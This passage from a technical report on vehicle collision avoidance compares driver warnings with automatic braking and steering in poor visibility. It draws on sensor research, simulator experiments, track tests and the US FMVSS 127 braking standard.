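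Weather can link driver and system failures that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hazards occur in fog. The driver and the system each miss 5 percent of hazards in clear weather and 60 percent in fog, and their failures are independent within each kind of weather. Overall, each misses 105 of the 1,000 hazards, and multiplying those two averages suggests that both will miss about 11. In fact, both miss about 38, and 36 of those are in fog. If the system missed only 10 percent of hazards in fog, both would miss 6 there instead of 36. A designer who tests a system mainly in good weather, or averages the results over all weather, will overestimate how well it backs up the driver.

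An obstruction such as a parked van can hide a child from both the driver and a camera behind the windscreen. Inagaki notes that systems relying on their own sensors can handle hazards within the driver's field of view or its equivalent, but may fail with those outside it. Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project therefore added radio communication with other vehicles and with the roadside, and tested it in 17 vehicles in 2005. When a car is reversing, the driver's blocked view is less of a problem, because a sensor in the rear bumper can detect a child the driver cannot see.

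### Cameras, radar, lidar and thermal imaging

The four main types of sensor share the driver's weaknesses to different degrees. An ordinary camera needs visible light, as the eye does. Lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses and radar with its own radio waves, so neither depends on headlamps. A thermal camera forms an image from the heat objects give off. The table combines ratings of ordinary cameras, lidar and radar from *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) and *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) with other evidence on pedestrians and thermal imaging.

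| Sensor | Darkness | Fog | Rain | Detecting pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good in adequate light |
| Lidar | Very good | Poor | Medium | Good at shorter range |
| Radar | Very good | Good | Good | Weak |
| Thermal camera | Very good | Uncertain | Weak on wet objects | Very good at night |

A camera is the sensor most likely to fail at the same time as the driver. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) lists glare, low sun, condensation, raindrops on the lens and loss of contrast in fog as camera problems, and nearly all of these also make it harder for a driver to see through a windscreen. Because a camera does not get tired or look at a phone, it is a good backup for an inattentive driver, but it is a poor one when conditions blind the driver.

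Radar copes with bad weather better than other sensors and fails for different reasons, so it complements them well in fog. But it has trouble with pedestrians, the people most at risk, because they reflect little radar energy. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) reports that radar in roadside tests in Colorado Springs detected vehicles 400 m away but misclassified people on foot. *RADE-Net* (2026) reports the same weakness in a radar-only detector for cars, although pedestrians were also rare in its data. Radar can also cause false activations, because signals that bounce off walls and barriers create "ghost" objects.

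Thermal imaging is best suited to detecting pedestrians on dark roads because people are usually warmer than their surroundings, and headlamps and clothing colour make little difference. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) describes how researchers combine thermal and ordinary images, or use thermal images to train a detector that works with an ordinary camera alone. The second approach is cheaper and may improve detection in dim images, but it cannot detect a person the camera did not record.

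The evidence on thermal cameras in bad weather conflicts. According to the roadside study, they detect pedestrians best in low visibility generally. But NHTSA reported in 1995 that wet objects show too little thermal contrast in rain or snow, and that infrared sensors might not reach as far as the naked eye in fog. Thermal cameras have improved since then, but rain still evens out surface temperatures, so the case for them is much stronger on a clear night than in a storm.

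Combining sensors helps, up to a point. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, scored detectors out of 100 on how well they found and located cars in recordings from different kinds of weather. A detector that combined lidar and radar scored 90 in fog, 59 in sleet and 54 in heavy snow. It scored only 77 in normal weather, so the foggy scenes were probably easier. Results for cars may not carry over to pedestrians. Still, snow and sleet appear to impair detection even with two sensors that do not need light.

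When snow, rain or fog covered the whole camera image, adding the camera as a third sensor lowered that detector's score from 59 to 56 and a weaker detector's score from 39 to 25. Park and colleagues avoided nearly all of the loss by training the software to estimate which parts of the image were reliable and to discount the rest. A braking system also needs to detect when its view is obscured, an ability at issue in a US investigation of Tesla's camera-based driving software. A self-test that checks only for faulty parts may miss the problem, because fog doesn't break the camera.

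### Slowing down early

If neither the driver nor the sensors can see far enough, the remaining option is to need less distance. A car can stop within the visible distance D if its speed v satisfies

vt + v²/2a ≤ D

where t is the time before braking starts and a is the braking rate. For a visible distance of 25 m, the highest safe speeds are:

| | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who brakes after 1.5 s | 41 km/h | 34 km/h |
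| Automatic braking after 0.3 s | 64 km/h | 47 km/h |

Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h would therefore let the warned driver in the example stop in time on a dry road. It would also help a driver who got no alarm because the sensors missed the pedestrian, if that driver saw the pedestrian at 25 m and reacted as quickly.

Slowing early is better than an emergency intervention when poor visibility lasts for a whole stretch of road, when the surface is slippery, or when the conditions impair the sensors as much as the driver's vision. The system only has to estimate how far its sensors and the driver can see, which is easier than detecting a particular pedestrian. An unnecessary reduction of 10 km/h is also far less dangerous than an unnecessary emergency stop. Because the driver has time to overrule the system, a warning, a lower speed setting or soft protection may be enough.

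Slowing early in poor visibility makes every such trip longer, whether or not anyone is in the road. At 40 instead of 50 km/h, 10 km takes three minutes longer. Slowing early also does little about a hazard that appears suddenly at close range. If a pedestrian may step out 10 m ahead, the driver would need to pass every row of parked cars at about 20 km/h. Emergency braking is better for such hazards because it doesn't affect ordinary driving.

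Drivers tend to follow more closely in fog. In motorway measurements cited by Saffarian and colleagues, about 30 percent of vehicles were within two seconds of the one ahead when visibility fell to 150 m, some 2.5 times the share in clear weather. A car that slows abruptly in such traffic may be hit from behind. This raises F, the extra cost of a false action, for emergency braking too, which weakens the case for automatic action even though fog strengthens it in another respect. Slowing gradually, before the fog becomes dense, avoids much of the risk.

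Telling drivers to keep a longer gap in fog may not work, because following closely has some benefits. Saffarian and colleagues tested 27 people in a simulator with fog so thick that the car ahead disappeared at about 35 m. The drivers felt more at risk and made more steering corrections when they could not see it. Other research suggests that drivers who stay close also notice changes in the lead car's speed sooner. A system that controls the gap in fog may therefore need to help with steering or show the driver where the car ahead is.

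### Restoring the driver's view

Night-vision systems show the driver an infrared or radar-based image of the road, on a screen or projected onto the windscreen. They address the first part of the problem, finding the hazard, and make an alert easier to believe because the driver can see what triggered it. Simpler measures also make hazards easier to see, without a screen; NHTSA's 1995 report lists ultraviolet headlamps, polarised headlamps and better tail lights.

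Improving the view works best when the hazard is far away and the right response is unclear. Suppose a thermal display shows someone standing beside a dark road 80 m ahead. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs 33 m to stop has more than three seconds to notice the image and work out what the person is doing. The driver can ease off, move over or keep watching. Automatic braking is not yet justified, because the person may never step into the road.

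At 25 m the display no longer helps. It takes time to read, and the driver in the example has less than a second to start braking. It can also distract the driver from the road, and a small screen may show distance and speed poorly.

There is little evidence that night vision prevents crashes. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, reports that small simulator studies generally show better driving in the dark with night vision, but it knew of no research based on actual crashes, probably because few cars have the system. One German estimate was that equipping 70 percent of cars could prevent 17.5 percent of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in poor visibility, or 0.1 percent of all crashes. SWOV also warns that drivers who see better may drive faster. In the 25 m example, if the display encouraged the driver to travel at 70 km/h instead of 50 and then failed to show the pedestrian,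 even the automatic brake would no longer stop the car in time.

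## Simulator experiments that compare warning with action

So far, the value of e_w, the chance that a warning averts a crash, has been assumed. Researchers can measure something close to it in a driving simulator by putting many drivers into the same emergency and counting the collisions. Much of this work comes from the University of Tsukuba in Japan, where Inagaki, Itoh and their student Yoshitomo Nagai compared warnings with automatic action between 2006 and 2008.

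### Lane closures on a simulated motorway

Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, put ten students aged 21 to 24 in a moving-base simulator. The students drove at about 80 km/h in the left lane of a two-lane motorway (Japan drives on the left) and learned of each lane closure 450 m before reaching it. Throughout the drive, they added two single-digit numbers aloud every three seconds, a task meant to reduce their awareness of the traffic.

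In one scenario, the driver's own lane closed while a faster car came up in the passing lane. By the time the driver wanted to move over, that car was in the blind spot, and the driver could see it only by looking carefully over the right shoulder. In another, the passing lane closed, and a fast car squeezed in between the driver and a slower car ahead, then braked hard.

Each student drove first with no aid. Half then drove with a spoken warning followed by automatic action, and half had the two in the opposite order. The automatic action was hard protection in the lane-change scenario, where the system cancelled the driver's steering and kept the car in its lane. In the cut-in scenario it was emergency braking. Every driver met each hazard twice, which gives 20 encounters per condition:

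| Collisions in 20 encounters | No aid | Warning | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes towards a hidden car | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Another car cuts in and brakes | 7 | 2 | 0 |

For lane changes, both warning and automatic action did significantly better than no aid, but for cut-ins only automatic braking did. The differences between warning and action are too small to rank them, since a gap of two collisions in 20 could easily be due to chance. Practice may also explain part of the improvement over no aid, because the unaided drive always came first. Inagaki and Itoh do not explain why three collisions happened even though the system was cancelling the driver's steering.

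Warning and action differed more clearly in drivers' opinions than in collisions. Drivers rated the two as equally effective in both scenarios and accepted automatic braking as readily as a warning, but they found cancelled steering significantly less acceptable than a warning. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that a warning suits the lane change and automatic braking suits the cut-in. For the steering, they suggested either making the wheel somewhat harder to turn instead of disabling it, or having the system announce what it is doing as it acts (level 6.5 on the scale of automation).

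*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007), a fuller report of this comparison, suggests that drivers objected mainly to being surprised. It found that they accepted action the system started by itself, as long as it could not surprise them. The students may have given low ratings less because they lost authority than because they turned the wheel and felt that the car did not respond.

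### When drivers misread the warning or the wheel

The next experiment replaced the cancelled steering with soft protection, which made the steering wheel slightly harder to turn. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* reports the collisions in four situations. In each, the driver was coming up behind a slower vehicle and had a reason to pull out.

| Collisions in 10 encounters | No aid | Warning | Soft protection |
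|---|---|---|---|
| A car in the blind spot | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| A car that is hard to see | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A car in the blind spot and a second one visible in the mirror | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, but the second car is far back | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The warning failed four times out of ten in the first situation, where the mirror showed an empty lane and some drivers went ahead anyway. It never failed when a second car was visible. A plausible explanation is that drivers believed the alarm when they could see something that might have caused it, even though they were looking at the wrong car.

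Soft protection, by contrast, worked every time the mirror was empty but failed once in each situation with a second car. In Itoh's interpretation, the driver who crashed thought the steering wheel had become heavy because of the car in the mirror. A driver who makes that mistake and judges the visible car to be far enough away will push through the resistance and hit the hidden one. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) concluded in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* that a warning sometimes fails to keep the driver safe and that a driver's mistaken reasoning can undo a soft protective action.

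An obvious fix is to tell the driver which car the system is responding to. Itoh describes a side mirror that swivels to show the blind spot. The mirror helped drivers recognise a vehicle there in a test, but nobody had yet checked whether it would prevent this misunderstanding.

With so few encounters, even a system with no collisions in ten could have a true failure rate of about 26 percent. Still, the first situation most resembles fog or darkness, because the driver gets an alarm and sees no reason for it. The earlier illustration of the cost rule assumed that soft protection averts 40 percentage points more crashes than a warning, the same gap as for the single hidden car here. Averaged over all four situations, the gap is only 5 points. With the same assumed costs, that raises the probability of danger at which soft protection becomes worthwhile from 2.4 to about 17 percent. The benefit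 of acting rather than warning depends heavily on whether the driver can see a reason to believe the warning.

### Soft protection against hard protection

Itoh and Inagaki (2012), in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, later compared a warning, a heavier steering wheel (soft protection) and cancelled steering (hard protection), again with a vehicle hidden from the driver. Hard protection avoided more collisions than soft protection, and this time drivers found it as acceptable as the other two. So drivers do not always dislike hard protection, even though they did in the first experiment. The case for soft protection over a warning is weaker. In one lane-change experiment of this kind, the two resulted in nearly equal numbers of collisions.

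Muslim and Itoh give the clearest numbers in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, which reports three experiments with 130 drivers in all. Their soft system stiffened the steering wheel to as much as 9.6 newton-metres and sounded a short tone. Turning the simulator's 38 cm wheel against that resistance would take about as much force at the rim as holding up a 5 kg weight. Their hard system disconnected the wheel from the tyres and steered the car itself, leaving the driver only the pedals. A third, adaptive system took over the steering when another car was in the blind spot. Otherwise it only stiffened the wheel, by an amount that depended on where the danger was.

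In the second experiment, four groups of ten drivers each faced four dangerous lane changes:

| Support | Collisions in 40 lane changes |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Soft protection | 10 |
| Adaptive mix | 5 |
| Hard protection | 0 |

A quarter of the lane changes with soft protection still ended in a crash, because drivers could override the wheel and some did. The 25-point gap between hard and soft protection is slightly larger than the 20 points assumed earlier, so under the cost rule hard protection would become the better choice at a danger probability of about 26 percent instead of 31, which is still a demanding requirement for a sensor.

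The systems in the first experiment had limited sensors. They could detect a car in the blind spot, but not a fast car approaching from further back, or a sudden stop by the vehicle ahead just after the driver or the system had broken off a lane change. Drivers assumed the systems were fully reliable. Soft protection ended in 39 collisions out of 96 and hard protection in 43, so taking away the driver's authority no longer had an advantage.

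Even a system that has correctly detected a car behind can be wrong to lock the steering wheel. In an example from Inagaki, a petrol tanker ahead brakes so hard that the driver cannot stop in time. A glancing collision with the car behind might then be far better than hitting the tanker.

In the second experiment, drivers trusted the adaptive system significantly more than the hard one, although the hard one had prevented every crash. A manufacturer might therefore prefer the adaptive system even if it allowed some collisions.

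*Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) used training to address drivers' misunderstanding of the system. Forty-two people drove in a simulator once a week for a month and met the same four kinds of hazard each time. They had 77 collisions in 168 lane changes on the first day, without help, and 26 on the second, with the adaptive system. After practical instruction, they had 8 on the third day and none on the fourth. Muslim and Itoh concluded that good design is not enough and that users also have to understand the system. They are probably right, though few car buyers will get comparable training. No comparison group practised without the system or without the instruction, so some of the improvement may have come from drivers learning the four hazards.

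Some designs leave the decision to the driver but automate the difficult part of the action. Itoh, Horikome and Inagaki proposed a system that steers around a pedestrian or an object, but only after the driver has braked. Because the driver decides that there is an emergency, the design follows the rule that the human must be in command, but it does not help drivers who fail to react at all.

The car and the driver are most likely to interfere with each other during a swerve, because both are using the same steering wheel. Suzuki, Wakasugi and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of the Effectiveness of Collision evasive lateral manoeuvre systems*, noted that few studies had looked at whether drivers accept automatic evasive steering, and built a system in a simulator to examine this interference. Work on automatic braking began much earlier.

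### Sounds, vibration and a nudge on the wheel

The Tsukuba experiments mostly used one kind of warning, a sound or a voice. In *Crash Warning Interface Metrics*, Robinson, Lerner and colleagues compared several kinds for NHTSA, along with mild automatic action. In a large simulator at the University of Iowa, 90 drivers followed a rural road for half an hour. Every so often they had to turn round and trace a simulated insect on a touch screen in the back seat, while the software steered the car gently out of its lane. When the car drifted, one group heard a sound, one felt the steering wheel vibrate, one got a weak steering correction, one got a strong correction, and a fifth got nothing.

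All four kinds of support worked better than no support. The weak correction did best on many of the measures, including how far the car strayed and how long it stayed out of its lane. The strong correction was best at preventing lane departures, and the sound was the worst of the four at this. A system that does part of the steering can therefore work better than an alert, though more force does not always improve the result.

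Robinson and colleagues also triggered a false activation as the drivers passed through a construction zone without drifting. Drivers with the strong correction steered earlier and more sharply than the others. This is rare direct evidence on F, the extra harm from a false action, because it shows that a false tug on the wheel can make the driver swerve beside roadworks.

As in Japan, people preferred the systems with which they performed worse. Those who had a sound or a vibration rated their system as more helpful, easier to interpret and more reliable than did those who had a steering correction.

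For hazards ahead, Robinson and colleagues compared a sound and a visual alert with a brief pulse of the brakes. Collisions did not differ between these groups and a third that got no warning. Drivers who felt the pulse braked less hard, with a peak deceleration 15 percent lower than the others. This suggests that a small action by the car can lead the driver to do less. The pulse only alerts the driver, so the result doesn't show how well automatic emergency braking works, since that goes on to stop the car.

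Warnings were much less effective in a related test on a real track. Sixty-four drivers, in groups of eight, were looking towards a display by the front passenger seat when the car ahead swerved away and revealed a stationary balloon car. The alert came 2.1 seconds before impact. All eight drivers without an alert hit the balloon car, as did all eight who had only a visual alert on the windscreen and seven of the eight who had only a beep. About half of those whose seat belt tightened avoided it, apparently because the tug turned them back towards the road. These drivers had never met the warning before, and with 2.1 seconds' notice some began to react but still crashed.

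### Driving in a simulated whiteout

The best evidence against automatic action as a general solution to poor visibility comes from Minnesota, where researchers developed a driver assistive system for vehicles that have to be out in snowstorms. The system locates the vehicle precisely by satellite and draws the edges of the lane on a transparent display in front of the driver. If the vehicle drifts, the system sounds a warning and vibrates the seat, but it does not steer.

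In a simulator experiment designed to compare visual, audible and tactile lane warnings, 24 snowplough operators, 17 state troopers and 14 ambulance drivers drove on a road completely covered in snow, with visibility of 90 m. None of the 55 could stay on the road without the driver aid, even at 8 km/h, but they drove at normal speeds with it. The researchers recommended giving all three warnings at once.

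At 8 km/h, it takes 40 seconds to drive 90 m, so these drivers had plenty of time to think and steer, but they had no sign of where the road went. Once the display showed them, they could steer for themselves and didn't need the system to do it. By contrast, when the pedestrian appears 25 m ahead, the right response is obvious but the driver has too little time to make it.

The Minnesota aid also works when snow hides the road from both eyes and cameras, because it relies on satellite positioning and a stored map. But the map shows only what was there when it was made, so it does not include a car stalled in the whiteout. A driver who travels at normal speed because the display shows the lane clearly will reach that car sooner. The vehicle therefore still needs a system that detects obstacles and, if necessary, brakes.

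Results outside the simulator were more modest. A trial on working ploughs produced too little driving in low visibility to judge the system, so Rakauskas, Ward and colleagues (2003), in *System Performance and Human Factors Evaluation of the Driver Assistive System (DAS)*, took ten drivers to a test track and created poor visibility artificially. Drivers held a steadier lane position and made fewer steering corrections with the aid than without it. Their speed did not change, but they reported more mental effort, since they had to read a display as well as watch the road. Rakauskas and colleagues warned that ten drivers were too few for firm conclusions. They also recommended that the system warn drivers before it loses its satellite position, when those who depend on it are worst off.

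The University of Minnesota's *New snowplow technology aims to improve winter road safety* presents the current driver-assist system as the product of decades of research. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Refining the Lane Boundary Guidance System for Snowplow Operators* (2023) reports that operators who used a version on two ploughs said they felt safer and could clear a lane in one pass instead of two. These are users' impressions, but the operators had worked many nights in bad conditions and could compare.

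### What false and missed alarms do to drivers

In most of these experiments the warning was right every time. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, made it fail on purpose. Their alarm sounded when the gap to the car ahead fell below

v₁t + v₁²/2a₁ − v₂²/2a₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the driver's car and the car ahead, a₁ and a₂ are their assumed braking rates (both 5.88 m/s²), and t is the driver's assumed reaction time, one second. With both cars at 80 km/h the warning distance is 22 m. If the car ahead has slowed to 60 km/h, it is 41 m.

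Eight drivers made 15 trips of about three minutes, and on each trip the car ahead braked hard once. The warning system gave false alarms on trips 7 to 9. On those trips, drivers took longer to brake after a warning, and their trust fell. Braking times and trust did not fully recover over the last six trips, although the system worked perfectly again.

The formula assumes the driver reacts in exactly one second, and at 80 km/h the car travels another 11 m for every extra half second. Sounding the alarm sooner would allow for drivers who react more slowly, but it would also produce more false alarms, which slow reactions further.

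In a second experiment with nine other drivers, the alarm failed to sound on trips 7 to 9. The drivers braked later than usual on those trips, and later than they did afterwards with no warning system. Those who had trusted the system most tended to be the most delayed, with one exception. The comparison with no system is not quite fair, because those drives came at the end, when the drivers had already seen the car ahead brake 15 times. It is still plausible that drivers who have learned to wait for an alarm are worse off when it fails than drivers who never had one.

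Missed alarms also reduced trust more than false alarms did. When fog degrades a system's sensors, raising its sensitivity causes false alarms and slower reactions, but lowering it leads to missed alarms, and drivers may take the silence to mean the road is clear.

Warnings can be timed so that drivers keep watching the road for themselves. Itoh describes an experiment with 20 drivers that compared an alarm timed to the point where each driver normally braked with a standard alarm, which was based on stopping distance and sounded earlier. In 520 emergencies with distracted drivers, there were 12 collisions without an alarm, three with the personal timing and none with the standard timing. But the standard alarm also changed people's habits. Some drivers seemed to wait for it instead of braking when the situation looked dangerous, and an earlier study had found that such drivers braked much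 later when no alarm came. With the personal timing, drivers braked at about the same point as they did with no alarm, which Itoh took as a sign that they were not relying on it too much. Whether the personal timing is better despite the three extra collisions depends on how often the alarm will fail.

Warnings can also convey the system's confidence. Akita, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2009) matched lane-change warnings to the reliability of the sensor's reading, to limit the loss of trust from false and missed alarms, and found in a simulator that the method worked. Matsuoka tested early notices of a possible collision ahead. The notices made driving safer, and drivers accepted them when the risk was medium or high, but no version balanced safety and acceptance well when the risk was lower, which is when drivers would hear the notices most often.

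### What a simulator leaves out

Abe and colleagues gave their drivers an emergency every three minutes, which would amount to 5,000 a year for someone who drives 250 hours a year. Drivers in such an experiment expect trouble and quickly learn what the alarm means, whereas a driver on the road may own a car for years before hearing its first justified warning. Simulators therefore probably overestimate e_w. The test-track drivers, who faced a single emergency with the balloon car and weren't prepared for it, did far worse with a beep than the Tsukuba students did with a voice, but the test-track drivers were also looking away from the road.

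Researchers also have to work hard to make people crash at all, which is why they distracted drivers with mental arithmetic and the insect in the back seat. In the Iowa experiment, the simulator hid the drift by leaving out the motion that a driver would feel in a real car. In Muslim and Itoh's experiments, drivers could not see a car in the blind spot by turning their heads. These conditions increase the number of collisions without an aid and make every kind of support look more useful than it would be to an ordinary driver who can glance over a shoulder.

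Simulators also favor automatic action because their software has the position of every vehicle. The protection never misses a hazard it is supposed to handle unless the experimenter builds in a weakness, as Muslim and Itoh did in their first experiment. For example, simulated fog can reduce the driver's visibility without affecting the radar.

Drivers in a simulator are in no physical danger from a crash. If they steer against a heavy wheel, they risk nothing worse than a red screen, and if the car brakes for no reason, no real vehicle can hit them from behind. This makes it hard to learn from simulators what consequences false actions would have on the road, or how long drivers would tolerate them. Even in Muslim and Itoh's month-long study, each driver spent only about five hours in the laboratory, and none had to decide whether to leave the system on in everyday driving.

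## Track tests of automatic braking in darkness and bad weather

On a test track, unlike in a simulator, the car's own sensors have to find the target. Track tests can therefore measure whether the system detects the hazard early enough to respond, which most simulator experiments assume.

### How a track test works

The target is a soft dummy that a car can hit without much damage. A pedestrian dummy usually has legs that swing as it moves, and it reflects radar roughly as a person does. A belt or a low motorised platform pulls it across the lane. A driver or a robot brings the car to a set speed and then normally doesn't touch the brake pedal. The testers time the dummy's movement so that the car would hit it with a chosen part of the bumper if nothing braked the car.

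For night tests, testers control the headlamp setting and measure the light on the road in lux. US dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux, about as much light as a full moon provides. A well-lit crossing may have 20 lux.

The pass criterion can change the result as much as the lighting does. Under the US standard, a car fails if it touches the dummy. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars, has long given partial credit for slowing down. A car that brakes from 60 to 10 km/h before hitting the dummy fails the US test, even though it has lost 97 percent of its kinetic energy and a pedestrian would probably survive.

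### Testing for false activation

A car could pass every collision test by braking at anything that might be an obstacle, so testers also need situations in which it should not brake. The US standard has two, the steel road plate and the gap between two parked cars. Both are hard for sensors because a steel plate reflects radar strongly and a car parked beside the lane can look like one parked in it.

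These tests catch a system that reliably makes one of two known mistakes, but they are much less informative about occasional mistakes. A system that brakes falsely at one steel plate in ten has a 90 percent chance of passing a single run. Testers would need 29 runs in a row without false braking to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below one in ten.

False braking in ordinary traffic is far rarer than that. To show with the same confidence that a car brakes falsely no more than once in 50,000 km, someone would have to drive it about 150,000 km without any false braking. Nobody can drive that far on a test track for every model. A manufacturer can instead run the software on recordings of everyday driving and count how often it would have braked, but outsiders then depend on the manufacturer's data.

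The tests are also limited by which situations they include. Truck drivers have told US regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on curves set off their automatic brakes, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. Neither is one of the two situations in the standard for cars.

### Pedestrian dummies at night

AAA, the American motoring association, tested four 2019 saloon cars with pedestrian detection: the Chevrolet Malibu, Honda Accord, Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry. In 40 percent of daylight runs at 20 mph (32 km/h), the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road. AAA found the systems ineffective at night.

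The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its first night-time ratings in 2022. It tested 23 models with both low and high beams. In one test, an adult dummy crossed the road ahead of a car travelling at 12 or 25 mph (19 or 40 km/h). In the other, the dummy was near the edge of the lane, facing away from a car travelling at 25 or 37 mph (40 or 60 km/h). Four models earned the top rating: the Ford Mustang Mach-E, Nissan Pathfinder, Toyota Camry and Toyota Highlander. More than half earned the lowest rating or no credit.

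The AAA and IIHS tests show that pedestrian automatic braking systems can vary widely in how well they work in the dark. The tests used different cars, speeds and scoring, so comparing their results does not measure progress between 2019 and 2022.

IIHS found an even wider gap between models in a study of reflective clothing published in January 2025. Three 2023 models drove at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in dark clothes, a reflective jacket or reflective strips. Over all the runs, the Honda CR-V hit the dummy 84 percent of the time, the Mazda CX-5 hit it 88 percent of the time, and the Subaru Forester hit it once.

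Reflective clothing on the pedestrian made automatic braking worse in the Honda and the Mazda, which did not slow down at all in many of those runs. The bright strips may break up the outline that the software has learned to recognise as a person. Road workers and police officers wear such strips so that drivers can see them when they have to stand near traffic at night.

This failure is unusual because the driver sees the pedestrian well but the system does not, whereas fog tends to make it hard for both the driver and the camera to see. An attentive driver can therefore compensate for the system's weakness, but a driver looking at a phone gets no help from the clothing or the car.

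The Forester's result also matters because its system relies on a pair of cameras, the sensors that darkness should impair most. It shows that a camera system can work on a dark road at city speed, but not that it works on a dark rural road. At 25 mph (40 km/h), a car braking at 9 m/s² stops in about 7 m, well within the reach of low beams. At 60 km/h it needs more than 15 m, plus the distance it covers before the system starts braking.

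### Simulated rain

Rain is harder to test than darkness because testers cannot reproduce the same natural rainfall for each run. In 2021, AAA simulated rain by spraying water over the windscreen of a moving car, in front of the camera. It tested four 2020 models, the Buick Enclave, Hyundai Santa Fe, Toyota RAV4 and Volkswagen Tiguan, against a stationary target car. Collisions occurred in 17 percent of runs at 25 mph and 33 percent at 35 mph (56 km/h).

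This method tests only one effect of rain, a blurred view through the glass. It leaves out the drops between the car and the target, water on the radar cover and the longer stopping distance on a wet road, so automatic braking could well perform worse in real rain. The target was also a whole car, which is much easier to detect than a pedestrian.

Collisions were twice as common at 35 mph as at 25. This fits the argument for slowing down early in poor visibility.

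### The Euro NCAP protocol

Euro NCAP has included pedestrian tests at night since 2018, with approach speeds of up to 60 km/h. Its current rating scheme, which took effect in 2026, scores a car on safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash. In the crash-avoidance part, Euro NCAP also varies its standard scenarios to check whether a system copes with traffic in general or only with the published test. The reflective-clothing results make this a sensible concern, because a manufacturer that tunes its software to one dummy in one set of clothes may learn little about how the software responds to other pedestrians.

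Rating programmes influence manufacturers because low scores are embarrassing and high scores are useful in advertising. A manufacturer can accept a lower score and still sell the car, but it cannot legally sell a car that fails the US standard.

### What the US standard requires

Congress ordered the US rule in the 2021 infrastructure law, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. It covers new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. In its later reply to carmakers' petitions, NHTSA (2024) divided the standard into four requirements.

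The first requirement, on equipment, is that the warning and the automatic braking must both operate for a vehicle ahead at any speed above 10 and below 145 km/h (6 to 90 mph). For a pedestrian, the upper limit is 73 km/h (45 mph).

In track tests at up to 100 km/h (62 mph), the car must not touch the vehicle ahead. In separate tests, it must not touch a pedestrian dummy in daylight or darkness. Between 100 and 145 km/h, the car must still brake automatically, but no test checks whether it avoids the collision.

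The third requirement is the pair of false-activation tests. The fourth is that the car must detect its own malfunctions and show the driver a warning light. Malfunctions include any loss of performance due solely to a blocked sensor, and any case in which the system lowers its own performance below the standard. This requirement is the most relevant to fog and snow, because the driver at least learns that the automatic brake may not help.

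### The carmakers' objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and other manufacturers, asked NHTSA to reconsider. Much of the dispute is about whether any car can meet the no-contact requirement. The Alliance pointed out that no vehicle in NHTSA's 2020 research met all the requirements. Among the 2023 models that NHTSA tested with a vehicle ahead, only one could avoid contact at every speed and in every scenario, though not on every run of the hardest test.

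NHTSA replied that this car cost less than the market average and that its maker had not designed it to meet the rule. The agency also cited IIHS tests in which vehicles approached a stationary target car at 70 km/h. The share that avoided the target on every run rose from 10 percent for 2023 models to 56 percent for 2024 models. NHTSA also argued that the law lets it force improvements in technology, so a standard can be practicable even if no existing car meets every requirement.

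The evidence on brakes is the least disputed. NHTSA's ordinary braking tests show that most vehicles stop much better than the law requires. The Alliance objected that in those tests a driver presses the pedal and no perception system is involved. The objection is fair, since the tests don't prove that automatic braking works. But they do show that the brakes are strong enough, so the difficulty lies in perception and decision.

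Carmakers also asked that the tests allow contact with the target at up to 10 km/h. A car braking at 9 m/s² that hits the target at 10 km/h would have needed only 43 cm more to stop. The Alliance cited NHTSA research on three vehicles in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If a car that would only just have stopped from 100 km/h brakes 0.15 seconds late, it needs another 4.2 m and hits the target at about 31 km/h. Manufacturers therefore have to design the system to brake earlier to leave a margin.

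A related request was to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. The main argument for this is that a car that usually avoids contact is still likely to fail at least one of many tests if it gets only one run at each. A car that avoids contact 95 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance of passing 20 different tests with one run each. To have a 95 percent chance of passing them all, it must fail no more than about one run in 390.

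But the proposed five-out-of-seven test is generous, because a car that hits the pedestrian one time in five would pass it 85 percent of the time. NHTSA refused both requests. A compromise might be to allow a repeat run only after a low-speed contact, which would distinguish a system that braked slightly late from one that never detected the pedestrian.

The objection most relevant to choosing between warning and acting is that, at motorway speeds, the no-contact rule makes the system brake while an alert driver may still be planning to steer round the obstacle. To stop from 100 km/h behind a stationary car, a vehicle that brakes at 9 m/s² must begin at least 1.5 seconds before impact. A driver can wait until 0.9 seconds before impact if the next lane is empty, since moving 2 m sideways takes that long at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². At 60 km/h the two limits are about equal. In terms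 of the cost rule, braking earlier means acting on a lower probability of danger, p, and on a road where false braking has a higher cost, F.

After NHTSA's November 2026 announcement, John Bozzella, who heads the Alliance, said that without substantial changes the standard would make cars drive unpredictably and erratically, and that manufacturers might withdraw some models, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. Physics supports part of the complaint, but much less so for pedestrians, where speeds are lower and the system can wait longer before it brakes.

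Some petitioners wanted a weaker rule, but Autotalks, a maker of communication chips, asked NHTSA to include radio communication between vehicles and their surroundings. NHTSA denied that petition too.

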